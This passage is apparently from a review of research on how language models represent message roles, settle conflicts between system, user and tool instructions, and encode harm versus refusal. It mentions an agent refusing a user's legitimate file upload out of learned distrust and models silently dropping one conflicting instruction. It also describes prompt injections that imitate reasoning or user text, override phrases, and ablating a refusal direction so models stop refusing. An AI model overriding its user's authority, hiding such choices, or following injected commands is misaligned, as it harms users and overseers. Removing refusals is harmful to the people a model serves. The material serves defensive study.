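The data from Ye and colleagues support the claim that the role label has a small effect compared with style along the directions their probes read. Their stated conclusion is stronger, that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal space. Taken literally, this can't be right, because their linear probes learned to detect the label's effect on neutral text. The tool label also moved every model in the table somewhat towards the tool role.

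The label might still be recorded somewhere those probes don't measure. In a footnote, the researchers say that by calling style and label the same feature, they mean only that the linear projections of the two overlap. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes rebuilding the probes in 128 variants for a Gemma model and 136 for a Qwen model. It reports that the best of them still performed significantly worse than role probes trained by its own method. If those better probes follow the true label, the activations hold more information about source than the original method extracted.

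Labels also affect behaviour. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a false step in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs, they presented the same claim, character for character, as a user message, a tool result or an entry in system memory. In most cases, models were much more likely to reject the claim openly when it had one of these labels than when it appeared in their own reasoning. The effect was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, although each combination had only 30 problems.

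Part of this gain came from putting the claim in a separate message, whatever its label. Comparing two outside labels avoids most of that problem. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B openly rejected the claim 60% of the time when the claim had a user label and 3% when it had a tool label. A short arithmetic statement doesn't sound much like any role, so its style gave little competing evidence about who was speaking. Both sets of results are consistent with labels influencing a model until a stronger cue contradicts them.

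Chen and colleagues found no significant effect from any label on gpt-oss-20b, the model behind most of the role-confusion results. This model may be unusually insensitive to labels, but it also already rejected the false claim 77% of the time without relabelling, which left little room for improvement.

Removing the style of reasoning from the text changed the model's behaviour substantially, which is good evidence that wording typical of reasoning helps these attacks succeed. It is weaker evidence that the wording works by changing how the model internally represents the role. Rewriting a passage changes many things at once, and CoTness might fall as a side effect of whatever made the attack fail. The data-theft result has the same limitation, because the researchers varied the wrappers and measured Userness but never set Userness directly. To test whether the role representation causes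 the behaviour, they would have to steer the activations along the role direction, keep the text the same, and see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did intervene on activations, though they defined role differently. They wrote user messages in which the same command was either something to carry out or part of a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. Probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B distinguished the two uses with an AUROC of about 0.92. AUROC is the chance that a random example of one class scores above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes still distinguished the two uses when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training the probes. A classifier given only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.51. These models therefore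 represent whether the user has authorised a command, at least when nobody is imitating the user.

Yu and colleagues then applied the direction that separates instructions from data to recorded agent runs from the AgentDojo benchmark. In the later layers, it separated hijacked runs from those in which the model resisted the attack, with an AUROC of up to 0.84. But editing activations along that direction left attack success on the benchmark's Slack tasks near its starting rate of 34.6%. Editing along a different direction, estimated from hijacked and resisted runs, lowered the rate to 21.2%. In simpler tests, editing along the instruction-data direction did change which tool the model chose, but only in the later layers.

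A direction can thus predict whether an attack will succeed without being an effective way to stop it. The same might be true of userness. However, there is some evidence that role-related directions can influence behaviour. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that steering along a system-user direction changes which of two conflicting instructions the model follows.

The findings are limited by access to model internals. Ye and colleagues probed four models with public weights, ranging from about 20 to 120 billion parameters. For o4-mini and three GPT-5 models they could measure only success rates, so they could only infer role confusion from behaviour. The data-theft curve comes from gpt-oss-20b alone. In an earlier version of that task, ordinary injections succeeded 26% of the time against this model and at most 2% of the time against the others. gpt-oss-20b also suits the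 method unusually well. Ye and colleagues say that user and assistant text separated clearly in every model they tried, but the reasoning role was less often linearly separable.

Later work on other models has found mostly similar results. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted role probes to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B and measured how much outside text registered as system text. They compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless inputs. On Qwen, the score separated successful attacks from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.82, and failed attacks from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.63. On Gemma, the figures were 0.80 and 0.76.

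The Gemma gap is small, and it is harder to interpret because the researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that presented the command as authoritative. These replacements made up 234 of the 569 successful Gemma attacks, and their added wording could have raised the system score by itself. Only 53 of Qwen's 800 successful attacks were replacements, so the Qwen result is more convincing. However, it still concerns the system role, while the original data-theft experiment measured the user role.

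*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) also reports results consistent with the style account, but finds that sensitivity to labels and sensitivity to a reasoning voice vary separately from model to model. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) asked 25 models directly about authorship. Only seven recognised their own messages, meaning that they claimed them at least ten percentage points more often than they claimed messages from the user or the system. This is indirect support, because a model may use different information to answer such a question than to determine which text to obey.

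### Perceiving the source and recognising the pattern

An agent may ignore a hostile command on a web page because it recognises the page as tool output, or because the command, such as a request to upload a secrets file, resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues call the first role perception and the second attack memorisation. A single test can't distinguish them because the agent behaves the same way in both cases.

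If the attacker changes the wording, an agent that identifies the source should still ignore the command because it comes from a web page, but one that relies on familiar patterns may obey any command that looks different enough from its training examples. This would explain the gap noted earlier between models' benchmark scores and their results against human red-teamers.

Pattern recognition also causes problems when there is no attack. A user may have good reason to ask an agent to upload a configuration file. If the agent has learned to distrust such requests wherever they appear, it will refuse, putting its own judgement of what is allowed in place of the user's authority.

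Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences rely on memorisation. Their probe results suggest that source perception was weak in the four models they examined, but don't establish that memorisation accounts for all the resistance. An agent could also reject a command because it has nothing to do with the user's task. For example, an agent summarising an encyclopedia article could refuse to send away secrets for this reason, even if it had never encountered the attack and had misread who was speaking. The experiments did not separate this possibility from memorisation.

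One of the probes that Gupta and Tembey compared was trained only to distinguish inputs with an injection from clean ones. On Qwen, it separated failed attacks from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.90, but the AUROC for successful attacks was only 0.64. This may be because blatant injections are easier both to recognise and to reject than subtle ones. However, recognising an injection doesn't guarantee that the model will resist it. In an experiment on Qwen3-8B that Gupta and Tembey cite, Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which a probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly noted the risk but took no defensive action.

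Newer models may have become better at resisting imitated reasoning without getting better at identifying its source. Ye and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that leading closed models could mostly withstand it, apparently by judging that the text did not sound like their own thinking. This explanation is their interpretation, which they could not check without access to the models' activations. If they are right, the models still judge the source by style, only more strictly. The models would also have to discount their real reasoning somewhat, which would make it a less reliable guide to what they do next.

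For models with public weights, developers could use role probes to check whether training against an attack also corrects how the model reads roles. After the training, they would again measure the Userness of user-style text under a tool label. If attack success has fallen but Userness is still 76% to 88%, the range in the four models above, the training has probably taught the model to recognise the attack without correcting how it reads roles.

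## How a model settles conflicts between instructions

A model that correctly identifies the source of every instruction can still follow the wrong one. To test for this, researchers give a model two incompatible instructions from sources of different rank and check which one the answer satisfies. Most tests use harmless instructions about things like the language or length of the reply, because a simple program can check the result.

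### What the first benchmarks measured

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples from nine tasks. In one task, the system message tells the model to extract the verbs from a text, while the user asks for a Spanish translation. Other tasks involve formatting rules, a secret password, or tool output that contains instructions.

Each task has three versions. The reference version puts all instructions in one user message. The aligned version spreads compatible instructions across roles, and the conflict version adds a lower-ranking instruction that contradicts a higher one. The table gives average scores, in percent, for completing the highest-ranking instruction.

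| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

For most of these models, spreading instructions across roles lowered scores only slightly, and the conflict caused nearly all of the drop. Llama-3.1 70B, however, lost 13.5 points before any conflict appeared. A low score doesn't always mean the model obeyed the lower-ranking source, because the scoring also penalises replies that carry out both instructions or ask which one to follow.

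In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) used a simpler design that combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as at least ten sentences against fewer than five. They placed each constraint of a pair in the system message in turn, which gave 1,200 tests. When a prompt contained only one constraint, the six models satisfied it between 74.8% and 90.8% of the time. When the constraints conflicted, the average share of replies that satisfied only the system message's constraint ranged from 9.6% for Qwen2.5-7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini.

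The models also favoured some constraints over others regardless of rank. With both constraints in the user message and no stated priority, all six favoured lowercase over capitals and at least ten sentences over fewer than five. A model that follows a system prompt asking for lowercase may therefore only be doing what it would have done anyway. Testing each pair again with the system and user constraints swapped helps distinguish such preferences from obedience. In the March 2026 version of the study, Geng and colleagues add that appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion influenced the models more than the system and user roles did.

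### Scores for newer models

Newer models do better on average, but their scores vary widely. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations for HiddenLayer, a security company. The average score on conflicts between system and user instructions was 84.6%. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4%.

These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025. Many of McCauley and colleagues' system instructions are prohibitions, so a model can satisfy them by refusing. In *Control Illusion*, a refusal to write ten sentences counts as a failure. The wording of the system prompt also matters. On a matched set of direct requests to break a rule, models complied with the system prompt 78.3% of the time when it only stated the rule, and 93.2% when it also included an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule.

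Models scored lower, at 69.6% on average, when the conflict was between the user and text returned by a tool. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all of these tests. Grok 4.20 fell from 92.7% on system-user conflicts to 61.2% on user-tool conflicts, and Qwen 3 235B fell to 5.4%. A model that follows the system prompt over the user may therefore still follow instructions in a web page that conflict with the user's.

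Further training can raise a model's scores on tests of conflicting instructions. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues raised GPT-5-Mini's average across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Reasoning before answering can also help. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 4.39% on IHEval's tool-use conflicts without reasoning and 26.60% with it.

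Success with two ranks of instructions does not carry over to many. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the IHEval team) tested models on messages whose instructions were marked with up to 12 numbered ranks. No model passed half of the 853 tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed about 40%. The scoring was strict because a model had to satisfy every winning instruction to pass a task, but accuracy also fell as the number of ranks rose.

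### Position and message boundaries

A system message normally comes before the user message, so a test of which one a model follows is also a test of whether it follows earlier or later text. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated role from position by keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and varying its position, role and written label. They tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, running the Qwen models with and without reasoning.

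Among replies that followed one of two conflicting lines, 72% to 95% followed the first when both lines were in one message. When the researchers put the same lines in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. Neither line was in the system message, so the difference came from splitting the text, not from a change of rank.

When an operator's policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, Qwen 3 followed the policy in 6% to 17% of replies and Qwen 3.5 in 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow a hierarchy, followed it in 63% and 76%. These figures exclude replies that followed neither side. If every usable reply is counted, the gpt-oss figures fall to about 35% and 51%, partly because the models sometimes took no action.

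When the task was to call a tool or write a file, putting the policy in the system message even seemed to weaken it. Every model followed the same text less often there than in an opening user message that labelled it as operator policy, by 6 to 49 percentage points. However, the chat templates also put the tool definitions in the system or developer message, so moving the policy also changed its position relative to those definitions. The experiment does not show which change caused the drop.

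### Forty-one conflicts in four conditions

In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (August 2026), Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the system role. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible constraints on language, formatting, word choice, tone, grammar and content. For example, one pair sets valid JSON, a data format, against plain prose, and another sets the past tense against the present. A program checks which constraint each reply satisfies.

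The researchers tested eight models under four conditions.

| Condition | System message | User message |
|---|---|---|
| A | One constraint | The task only |
| B | None | The same kind of constraint, with the task |
| C | One constraint | The opposing constraint, with the task |
| D | None | Both constraints, with the task |

Conditions A and B check whether a model can follow the constraints when nothing contradicts them. All eight models did so at least 94% of the time. Condition C introduces the conflict. The researchers ran it in both arrangements, with 50 tasks and 25 combinations of system and user wording. Including the controls, each model received 114,800 prompts.

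The system compliance rate is the share of replies in condition C that satisfy the system's constraint and not the user's. It ranged from 0.10 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.96 on the most compliant model. A high rate could still reflect a preference for whichever instruction comes first. The second measure, the system authority delta, is meant to remove that effect:

*authority delta = system compliance rate in C − rate at which the same instruction wins in D when listed first*

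The calculation uses only the plainest wording of condition C. For example, a hypothetical model might follow the system message's instruction in 60 of 100 conflicts, but follow the same instruction in 75 of 100 when both instructions are in the user message. Its delta is 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15. A second hypothetical model might follow the instruction in 40 of 100 conflicts when it is in the system message and 20 of 100 when it is in the user message, for a delta of +0.20. The second model follows the system message less often than the first, but it is more likely to follow an instruction placed in the system message than the same instruction placed in the user message.

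The eight real models fall into three groups.

| Group | Models and authority delta |
|---|---|
| System role helps | Gemma-4-31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20), Gemma-4-E4B (+0.19) |
| Little effect | Gemma-3-27B (+0.02), Gemma-4-E2B (−0.03) |
| System instruction wins less often | Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15), Llama-3.3-70B (−0.26), Llama-3.1-8B (−0.29) |

Gemma-3-27B's result may simply reflect its chat template, which has no system role and copies the system text into the user's turn. The label "anti-hierarchy", which Balp-Straffon and colleagues give the last group, may be too strong, because a delta of −0.29 could come from the message boundary alone. Condition D puts both instructions in one message, where Laddha and colleagues found a large advantage for the first. Splitting two lines between messages lowered the first line's share by 20 to 61 points in their models, even without a system message.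 They did not test Llama or Qwen2.5, so this explanation is only a possibility. The positive result for gpt-oss-20b looks stronger given this effect. Splitting the lines lowered the first line's share by about 23 points on that model, and the system role apparently more than made up for a similar loss.

A user message with an instruction to disregard earlier instructions cut compliance with the system prompt to 0.02 or less on both Llama models, but had no comparable effect on the three models in the first group. Adding a strong assertion of authority to the system prompt raised compliance by 0.27 on gpt-oss-20b but barely changed it on Llama-3.1-8B.

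A model can point out a conflict between instructions and still resolve it incorrectly. Gemma-3-27B commented on the contradiction in 34.3% of its replies, yet its delta was close to zero. Using a keyword search, Laddha and colleagues found that, in the models they tested, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one instruction over the other flagged the conflict or hedged. Users will therefore seldom learn that the model has dropped one of the instructions.

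### Reading the winner from the activations

When instructions conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B almost always followed the user's. It may not have represented the conflict, or it may have represented the outcome internally and still favoured the user's instruction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues looked for an internal sign of the outcome in the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

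The researchers selected equal numbers of system wins and user wins, and trained linear probes to predict which side won. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on system wins and the accuracy on user wins, so guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 0.5.

A classifier that doesn't use the model's activations is a better baseline than guessing. The researchers trained one on four surface facts: which pair of constraints was in conflict, how the system message was worded, how the user message was worded, and which constraint was in the system message. It reached 80% accuracy because the model follows some constraints much more often than others. The activations therefore appear to add 17 percentage points.

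That gap may overstate what they add. The surface classifier gives each fact a separate weight and sums them, so it can't represent many combinations of facts. Suppose a model prefers plain text to JSON and the present tense to the past, no matter who asks. Which instruction it follows then depends on the constraint pair and the arrangement together. Geng and colleagues found such preferences. A surface classifier that included these combinations might come closer to 0.97.

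The researchers repeated the probing on two other models and found peak accuracies of 0.951 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.930 for gpt-oss-20b, but both peaks came from the response side. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best position was the last token of the reply, where a probe could succeed by detecting which format the model had already used in its answer. In both models, probes trained on one category of constraint also did poorly on other categories, averaging 0.50 and 0.56. This is evidence against a single general signal for "the system wins", at least in a form these probes can find.

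### Steering towards the system

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested whether the signal affects behaviour by steering Llama-3.1-8B on four of the 41 conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and two opening greetings. They trained a separate probe for each conflict at layer 12, averaged the four probe directions, and added the average to the activations while the model generated text.

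Without steering, the model followed the system instruction in 13.2% of coherent replies. At the most effective steering strength, it did so in 53.0%. With one of the other directions, 98.3% of the replies were repetitive loops, and the checking program still counted 27.6% of them as following the system instruction.

The average direction worked better than any single conflict's direction. At a somewhat lower strength, the average reached 0.395, while the four separate directions reached between 0.11 and 0.26. This may be because each separate direction partly encodes details of its own conflict, such as list markers, and averaging reduces these while keeping what the conflicts share.

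The gain was uneven. With steering, the model followed the system message more than 65% of the time in six of the eight cases (four conflicts, each in two arrangements). For lists and greetings, steering worked whichever constraint was in the system message. For the other two conflicts, it worked in only one arrangement. For example, steering helped when the system message asked for plain text but not when it asked for JSON, as one would expect if the direction pushed the model towards plain text whichever message asked for it. The results for lists and greetings are therefore better evidence that steering changed how much weight the model gave the system message.

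Another weakness of the tense results is that the program treated the absence of past-tense verbs as evidence of the present tense. In one case, the steered model responded to a question about saving money with despairing predictions in the future tense instead of an answer, and it still received credit for following the system instruction.

### Why an accurate probe may not steer

The direction that best separated system wins from user wins on the four conflicts barely steered the model. It raised the system compliance rate only to 0.156 and introduced refusals and repetition. Balp-Straffon and colleagues had calculated it with a variation on the difference of means:

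*direction = Σ⁻¹ × (mean activation when the system wins − mean activation when the user wins)*

The covariance matrix Σ measures how much the numbers in the activation vary, separately and together, within each group. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to numbers that vary little. This improves classification because a small but consistent difference between the groups is a reliable way to tell them apart.

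In an invented example with two uncorrelated numbers, the first averages 10 when the model follows the system instruction and 0 when it follows the user instruction, with a variance of 100 in each group. The second averages 0.2 and 0, with a variance of 0.001 in each group. The groups overlap heavily on the first number, where the averages differ by one standard deviation, and hardly at all on the second, where they differ by about six. The formula gives the first number a weight of 10 / 100 = 0.1 and the second a weight of 0.2 / 0.001 = 200.

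The resulting direction lies almost entirely along the second number. Steering along it with strength 7 would push that number far beyond its normal range and leave the first almost unchanged. If the later layers use the first number to choose between the instructions, the model will still follow the same one. The extreme value may also disrupt the text. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but the same mechanism could explain the poor steering and the broken replies.

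Accurate probes can also point in very different directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the covariance-based direction and the plain difference of means both distinguished system wins from user wins, but they were almost perpendicular. Their absolute cosine similarity averaged 0.022 across layers, where 1 would mean that they lay along the same line. A probe's accuracy alone therefore cannot identify the direction that the model uses.

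A probe may also detect only a by-product of the decision, which *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes as readable in the activations but having no causal effect on the output. This might explain why Yu and colleagues' direction was better at predicting hijacking than at preventing it.

### A steering vector from social authority

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, had studied the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, with less success at steering. Zeng compared conflicts between system and user instructions with conflicts between two instructions in the user message that differed in social standing. The second kind included, for example, a chief executive's instruction against an intern's, or one backed by a majority against one backed by a minority.

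Zeng's probes predicted which instruction the model would follow, with an AUROC above 0.89 in every setting. The probes could already predict the outcome by about layer 10. The probe directions for system-user conflicts differed from those for all three kinds of social conflict, so the model apparently represented the system prompt's authority differently from a chief executive's.

In the steering experiment, Zeng tried to give the system prompt the influence of social consensus. Zeng subtracted the mean activation on system-user conflicts from the mean on consensus conflicts and added the difference at layer 12. The only test question asked for the capital of China, with opposing word limits from the system prompt and the user. At high strengths, the vector shortened the answer whether the system prompt or the user called for a short one. When the system prompt did, a random vector of equal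 magnitude had a partly similar effect.

Zeng concluded that the vector strengthens instruction-following regardless of role. The workshop abstract of *Who is In Charge?* describes it as boosting whichever instruction the model may have preferred internally. But the test used only one question and one type of constraint, so the result also fits the simpler explanation that the vector just shortens replies.

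The two steering studies built their vectors from different contrasts, so their results do not contradict each other. Zeng compared two kinds of conflict, so the vector captured the difference between a consensus prompt and a system-user prompt. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared conflicts that the system won with conflicts that the user won, a contrast closer to the behaviour they wanted to change. They also tested their vector on far more replies, 768 for each setting, but their evidence that steering works comes from one model and four conflicts.

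### When the contested instruction concerns harm

All 41 conflicts, like Zeng's, concern the form or content of harmless text. A model has no safety reason to prefer bullets to numbers, so these experiments are suited to measuring how it ranks instructions. If the request were harmful, a refusal could come from the system prompt's authority or from safety training, and we could not tell which from the reply alone.

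Results for formatting are a poor guide even to other kinds of instruction. In the tool conflicts that McCauley and colleagues tested, models resisted attempts to change the format of a reply 49.8% of the time on average, and attempts to make them disclose information 80.3% of the time. For one model, GLM 5, the figures were 38.0% and 90.8%. In IHEval, GPT-4o scored 49.5% on single-turn formatting conflicts but over 90% on both password tasks, whereas Qwen-2 72B scored between 34% and 37% on all three. A model's success at keeping a password secret also doesn't show that it recognises dangerous requests.

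Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to safety-critical conflicts. Two results weakly suggest a link between settling conflicts and refusing. Llama-3.1-8B included some form of refusal in 6.9% of its replies to conflicting instructions, though the prompts contained nothing harmful, and steering along the best-separating direction produced more refusals. These refusals might reflect an overlap with the direction that controls refusal, or only the confusion that contradictory prompts and large interventions cause. An experiment could separate the effects of rank and harm by varying how harmful the contested instruction is while keeping its source and position fixed.

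## How harm and refusal are represented inside a model

A direction calculated from harmful and harmless prompts can mix the harmfulness of a prompt with the model's upcoming refusal. The first work on refusal did not separate the two.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean activation on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at each template token after the user's text, which gave them a set of candidate directions. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing little else.

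Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers ablated the direction at every layer and token, the models largely stopped refusing. When the researchers added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, the models refused those too. One model, asked about the health benefits of yoga, declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

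That answer has two possible explanations. The added direction may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, which led it to refuse. Or it may have committed the model to refusing, and the model then produced a reason that fitted. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger". Their selection method could not distinguish between these explanations, because a direction for harm and a direction for refusal would both change how often a model refuses.

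The choice of defence depends on whether the model still represents the harm during an attack. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that if it does, the link between that representation and refusal needs repair, but if the attack has degraded the representation, the model needs more or better safety training data. The researchers tried to tell these cases apart with a probe, but withdrew the attempt because their evidence for the probe was only correlational.

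According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can have families of directions that each control refusal. The vector that Arditi and colleagues selected may therefore be one of many that do this.

Each model also needs its own refusal direction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared one-billion-parameter models that had received the same safety training. The average cosine similarity between two models' refusal directions was 0.947 when the models came from the same pretraining run, but −0.021, or almost perpendicular, when they came from separate runs on the same data. After the researchers rotated one model's activation space to line up with another's, a direction taken from one model affected the other's refusals about 90% as strongly, on average, as the other's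 own direction did.

In the same study, Chang and colleagues tested whether the refusal signal determines which prompts a model refuses. Separately pretrained models refused partly different jailbreak prompts, and their refusals matched less closely than those of two copies of one pretrained model. For each prompt, the researchers set one model's refusal signal to the value it had in another model, after adjusting for scale. This closed about 48% of the gap in agreement. When they assigned the borrowed values to the wrong prompts, agreement fell. The signal along this direction therefore affects individual refusal decisions, but it doesn't account for all the differences between the models.

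### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether models represent harmfulness apart from refusal. They recorded activations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Either activation could reflect the whole request, because the instruction is complete by the first of these tokens.

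Arditi and colleagues looked only at the template tokens that follow the instruction. Zhao and colleagues looked at earlier tokens because they had noticed that models refused less often when the template tokens were missing. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | With the closing template tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 85.3 |
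| Llama 3 8B | 96.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0 | 81.3 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models may not form a refusal signal until they process these tokens. But the models learned to refuse in conversations with a complete template, so an incomplete one might weaken refusal just because it is unfamiliar. All three models still refused most of the requests, so refusal cannot depend entirely on the missing tokens.

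The researchers next sorted prompts into four groups, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. In two of the groups the model behaved as intended, refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. In the other two it mistakenly accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. For example, Llama 3 refused a harmless request for the easiest way to "sever" the user's employment with a company.

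At each position, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts to get one centre, and those of accepted harmless prompts to get another. They then checked which centre was closer to the activations of harmful prompts the model wrongly accepted and harmless prompts it wrongly refused.

| Group | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful prompts | Closer to accepted harmless prompts |
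| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless prompts | Closer to refused harmful prompts |

The mistakes grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's response at the end of the template. The grouping by response appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. The researchers also tested the neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the instruction grouped both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all three models.

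The change in grouping between token positions is better evidence than the grouping at either position alone. Harmful and harmless prompts may differ in topic or style, which could produce one of the two groupings but would not easily explain why the same prompt moves from one group to the other a few tokens later.

### The harm and refusal scores

Zhao and colleagues used this comparison to compute two scores for each prompt. Both are cosine similarities, this time signed, so opposite vectors score −1.

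*harm score = average over layers of (similarity to the harmful centre − similarity to the harmless centre)*

*refusal score = average over layers of (similarity to the refused centre − similarity to the accepted centre)*

The harm score uses activations and centres from the end of the instruction, and the refusal score uses those from the end of the template. Suppose a model with three layers receives a harmful request and answers it. With invented similarities, the calculation might look like this:

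| Layer | Harmful centre | Harmless centre | Difference | Refused centre | Accepted centre | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 | +0.07 | 0.50 | 0.56 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.52 | +0.19 | 0.44 | 0.63 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.58 | +0.10 | 0.47 | 0.61 | −0.14 |
| Average | | | **+0.12** | | | **−0.13** |

When a prompt has a positive harm score and a negative refusal score, the model by this measure represented the request as harmful and accepted it anyway. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in many of the harmful requests that Llama 2 accepted. The harmless requests that it refused had clearly negative harm scores. For prompts the model handled correctly, the two scores rose and fell together. The researchers also applied the scores to jailbreak prompts and built a detector from the harm score.

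A score of zero means only that an activation is equally similar to both centres. Treating zero as the boundary between harmful and harmless is a convention, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the best threshold may lie elsewhere because the clusters overlap. If ordinary harmless prompts averaged +0.10 in the invented model, a score of +0.12 would be unremarkable. Comparing scores, such as those of a plain request and a disguised version of it, is safer than interpreting the sign of a single score.

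Averaging over layers can also hide a change partway through the model. A prompt might resemble harmful prompts strongly in early layers and harmless ones in late layers, yet still look closer to harmful prompts on average. The late layers are closer to the output, so the model might no longer represent the harm when it produces its answer.

### The inverted-answer test

Subtracting the centre of the activations for harmless prompts from the centre for harmful prompts, both taken at the end of the instruction, gives a harmfulness direction. A similar subtraction between refused and accepted prompts, at the end of the template, gives a refusal direction. On Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with an average of 0.57 between the activations of refused prompts and the refusal direction.

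A similarity of 0.1 suggests that the harmfulness and refusal directions are mostly distinct, but they come from different tokens, and a model might encode the same property differently at each token. Ordinary steering doesn't distinguish them either. When Zhao and colleagues steered Llama 3 on harmless requests, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on Llama 2 and Qwen2.

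They therefore designed a test in which harm and refusal should lead to opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. A direction that represents harm should push the model towards "Certainly", while one that represents refusal should push it towards "No", a word typical of refusals. The table gives the main results for Qwen2.

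| Request | Intervention | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Changes to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | Stays at "No" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Changes to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Stays at "Certainly" |

The researchers found similar patterns with other wordings of the question and on Llama 3. They had to adapt the question to each model, because the models sometimes ignored it and responded to the original request.

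The results for the harmfulness direction are the most informative because adding it changed the model's answer to an explicit question about harm. The refusal direction did not change the model's "No", which is harder to interpret because the direction may have had no effect or may have pushed the model towards the answer it was already giving. The "No" also answers the question rather than refusing to answer it.

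When Zhao and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction on harmless requests, the model tended to answer "Certainly". If the direction represented harm, subtracting it should have made the requests look even safer and left the answer at "No". The result is easier to explain if the direction makes the model more likely to use words of refusal and less likely to use words of agreement.

The two directions were not tested in quite the same way. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to all tokens, including the template, because it had almost no effect on Qwen2 when added to the instruction alone. This makes the sizes of the effects hard to compare, but it doesn't undermine the main conclusion, because at the instruction tokens only the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer.

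### What the harmfulness direction may be reading

A direction in a model's activations can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones by their wording. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes for harmful prompts on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from their training datasets, but a simple classifier that counted words and word pairs did nearly as well. The probes often failed on other datasets. One probe on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 recognised only 2.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a public benchmark.

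The researchers then replaced the dangerous content of harmful prompts with something innocent but kept the grammar. The probes still labelled most of these prompts as malicious, so their accuracy fell to 8–37%. When the researchers also reworded the innocent prompts, accuracy rose to 83–100%. The probes had evidently learned how harmful requests are usually phrased. They also wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts that contained words such as "kill".

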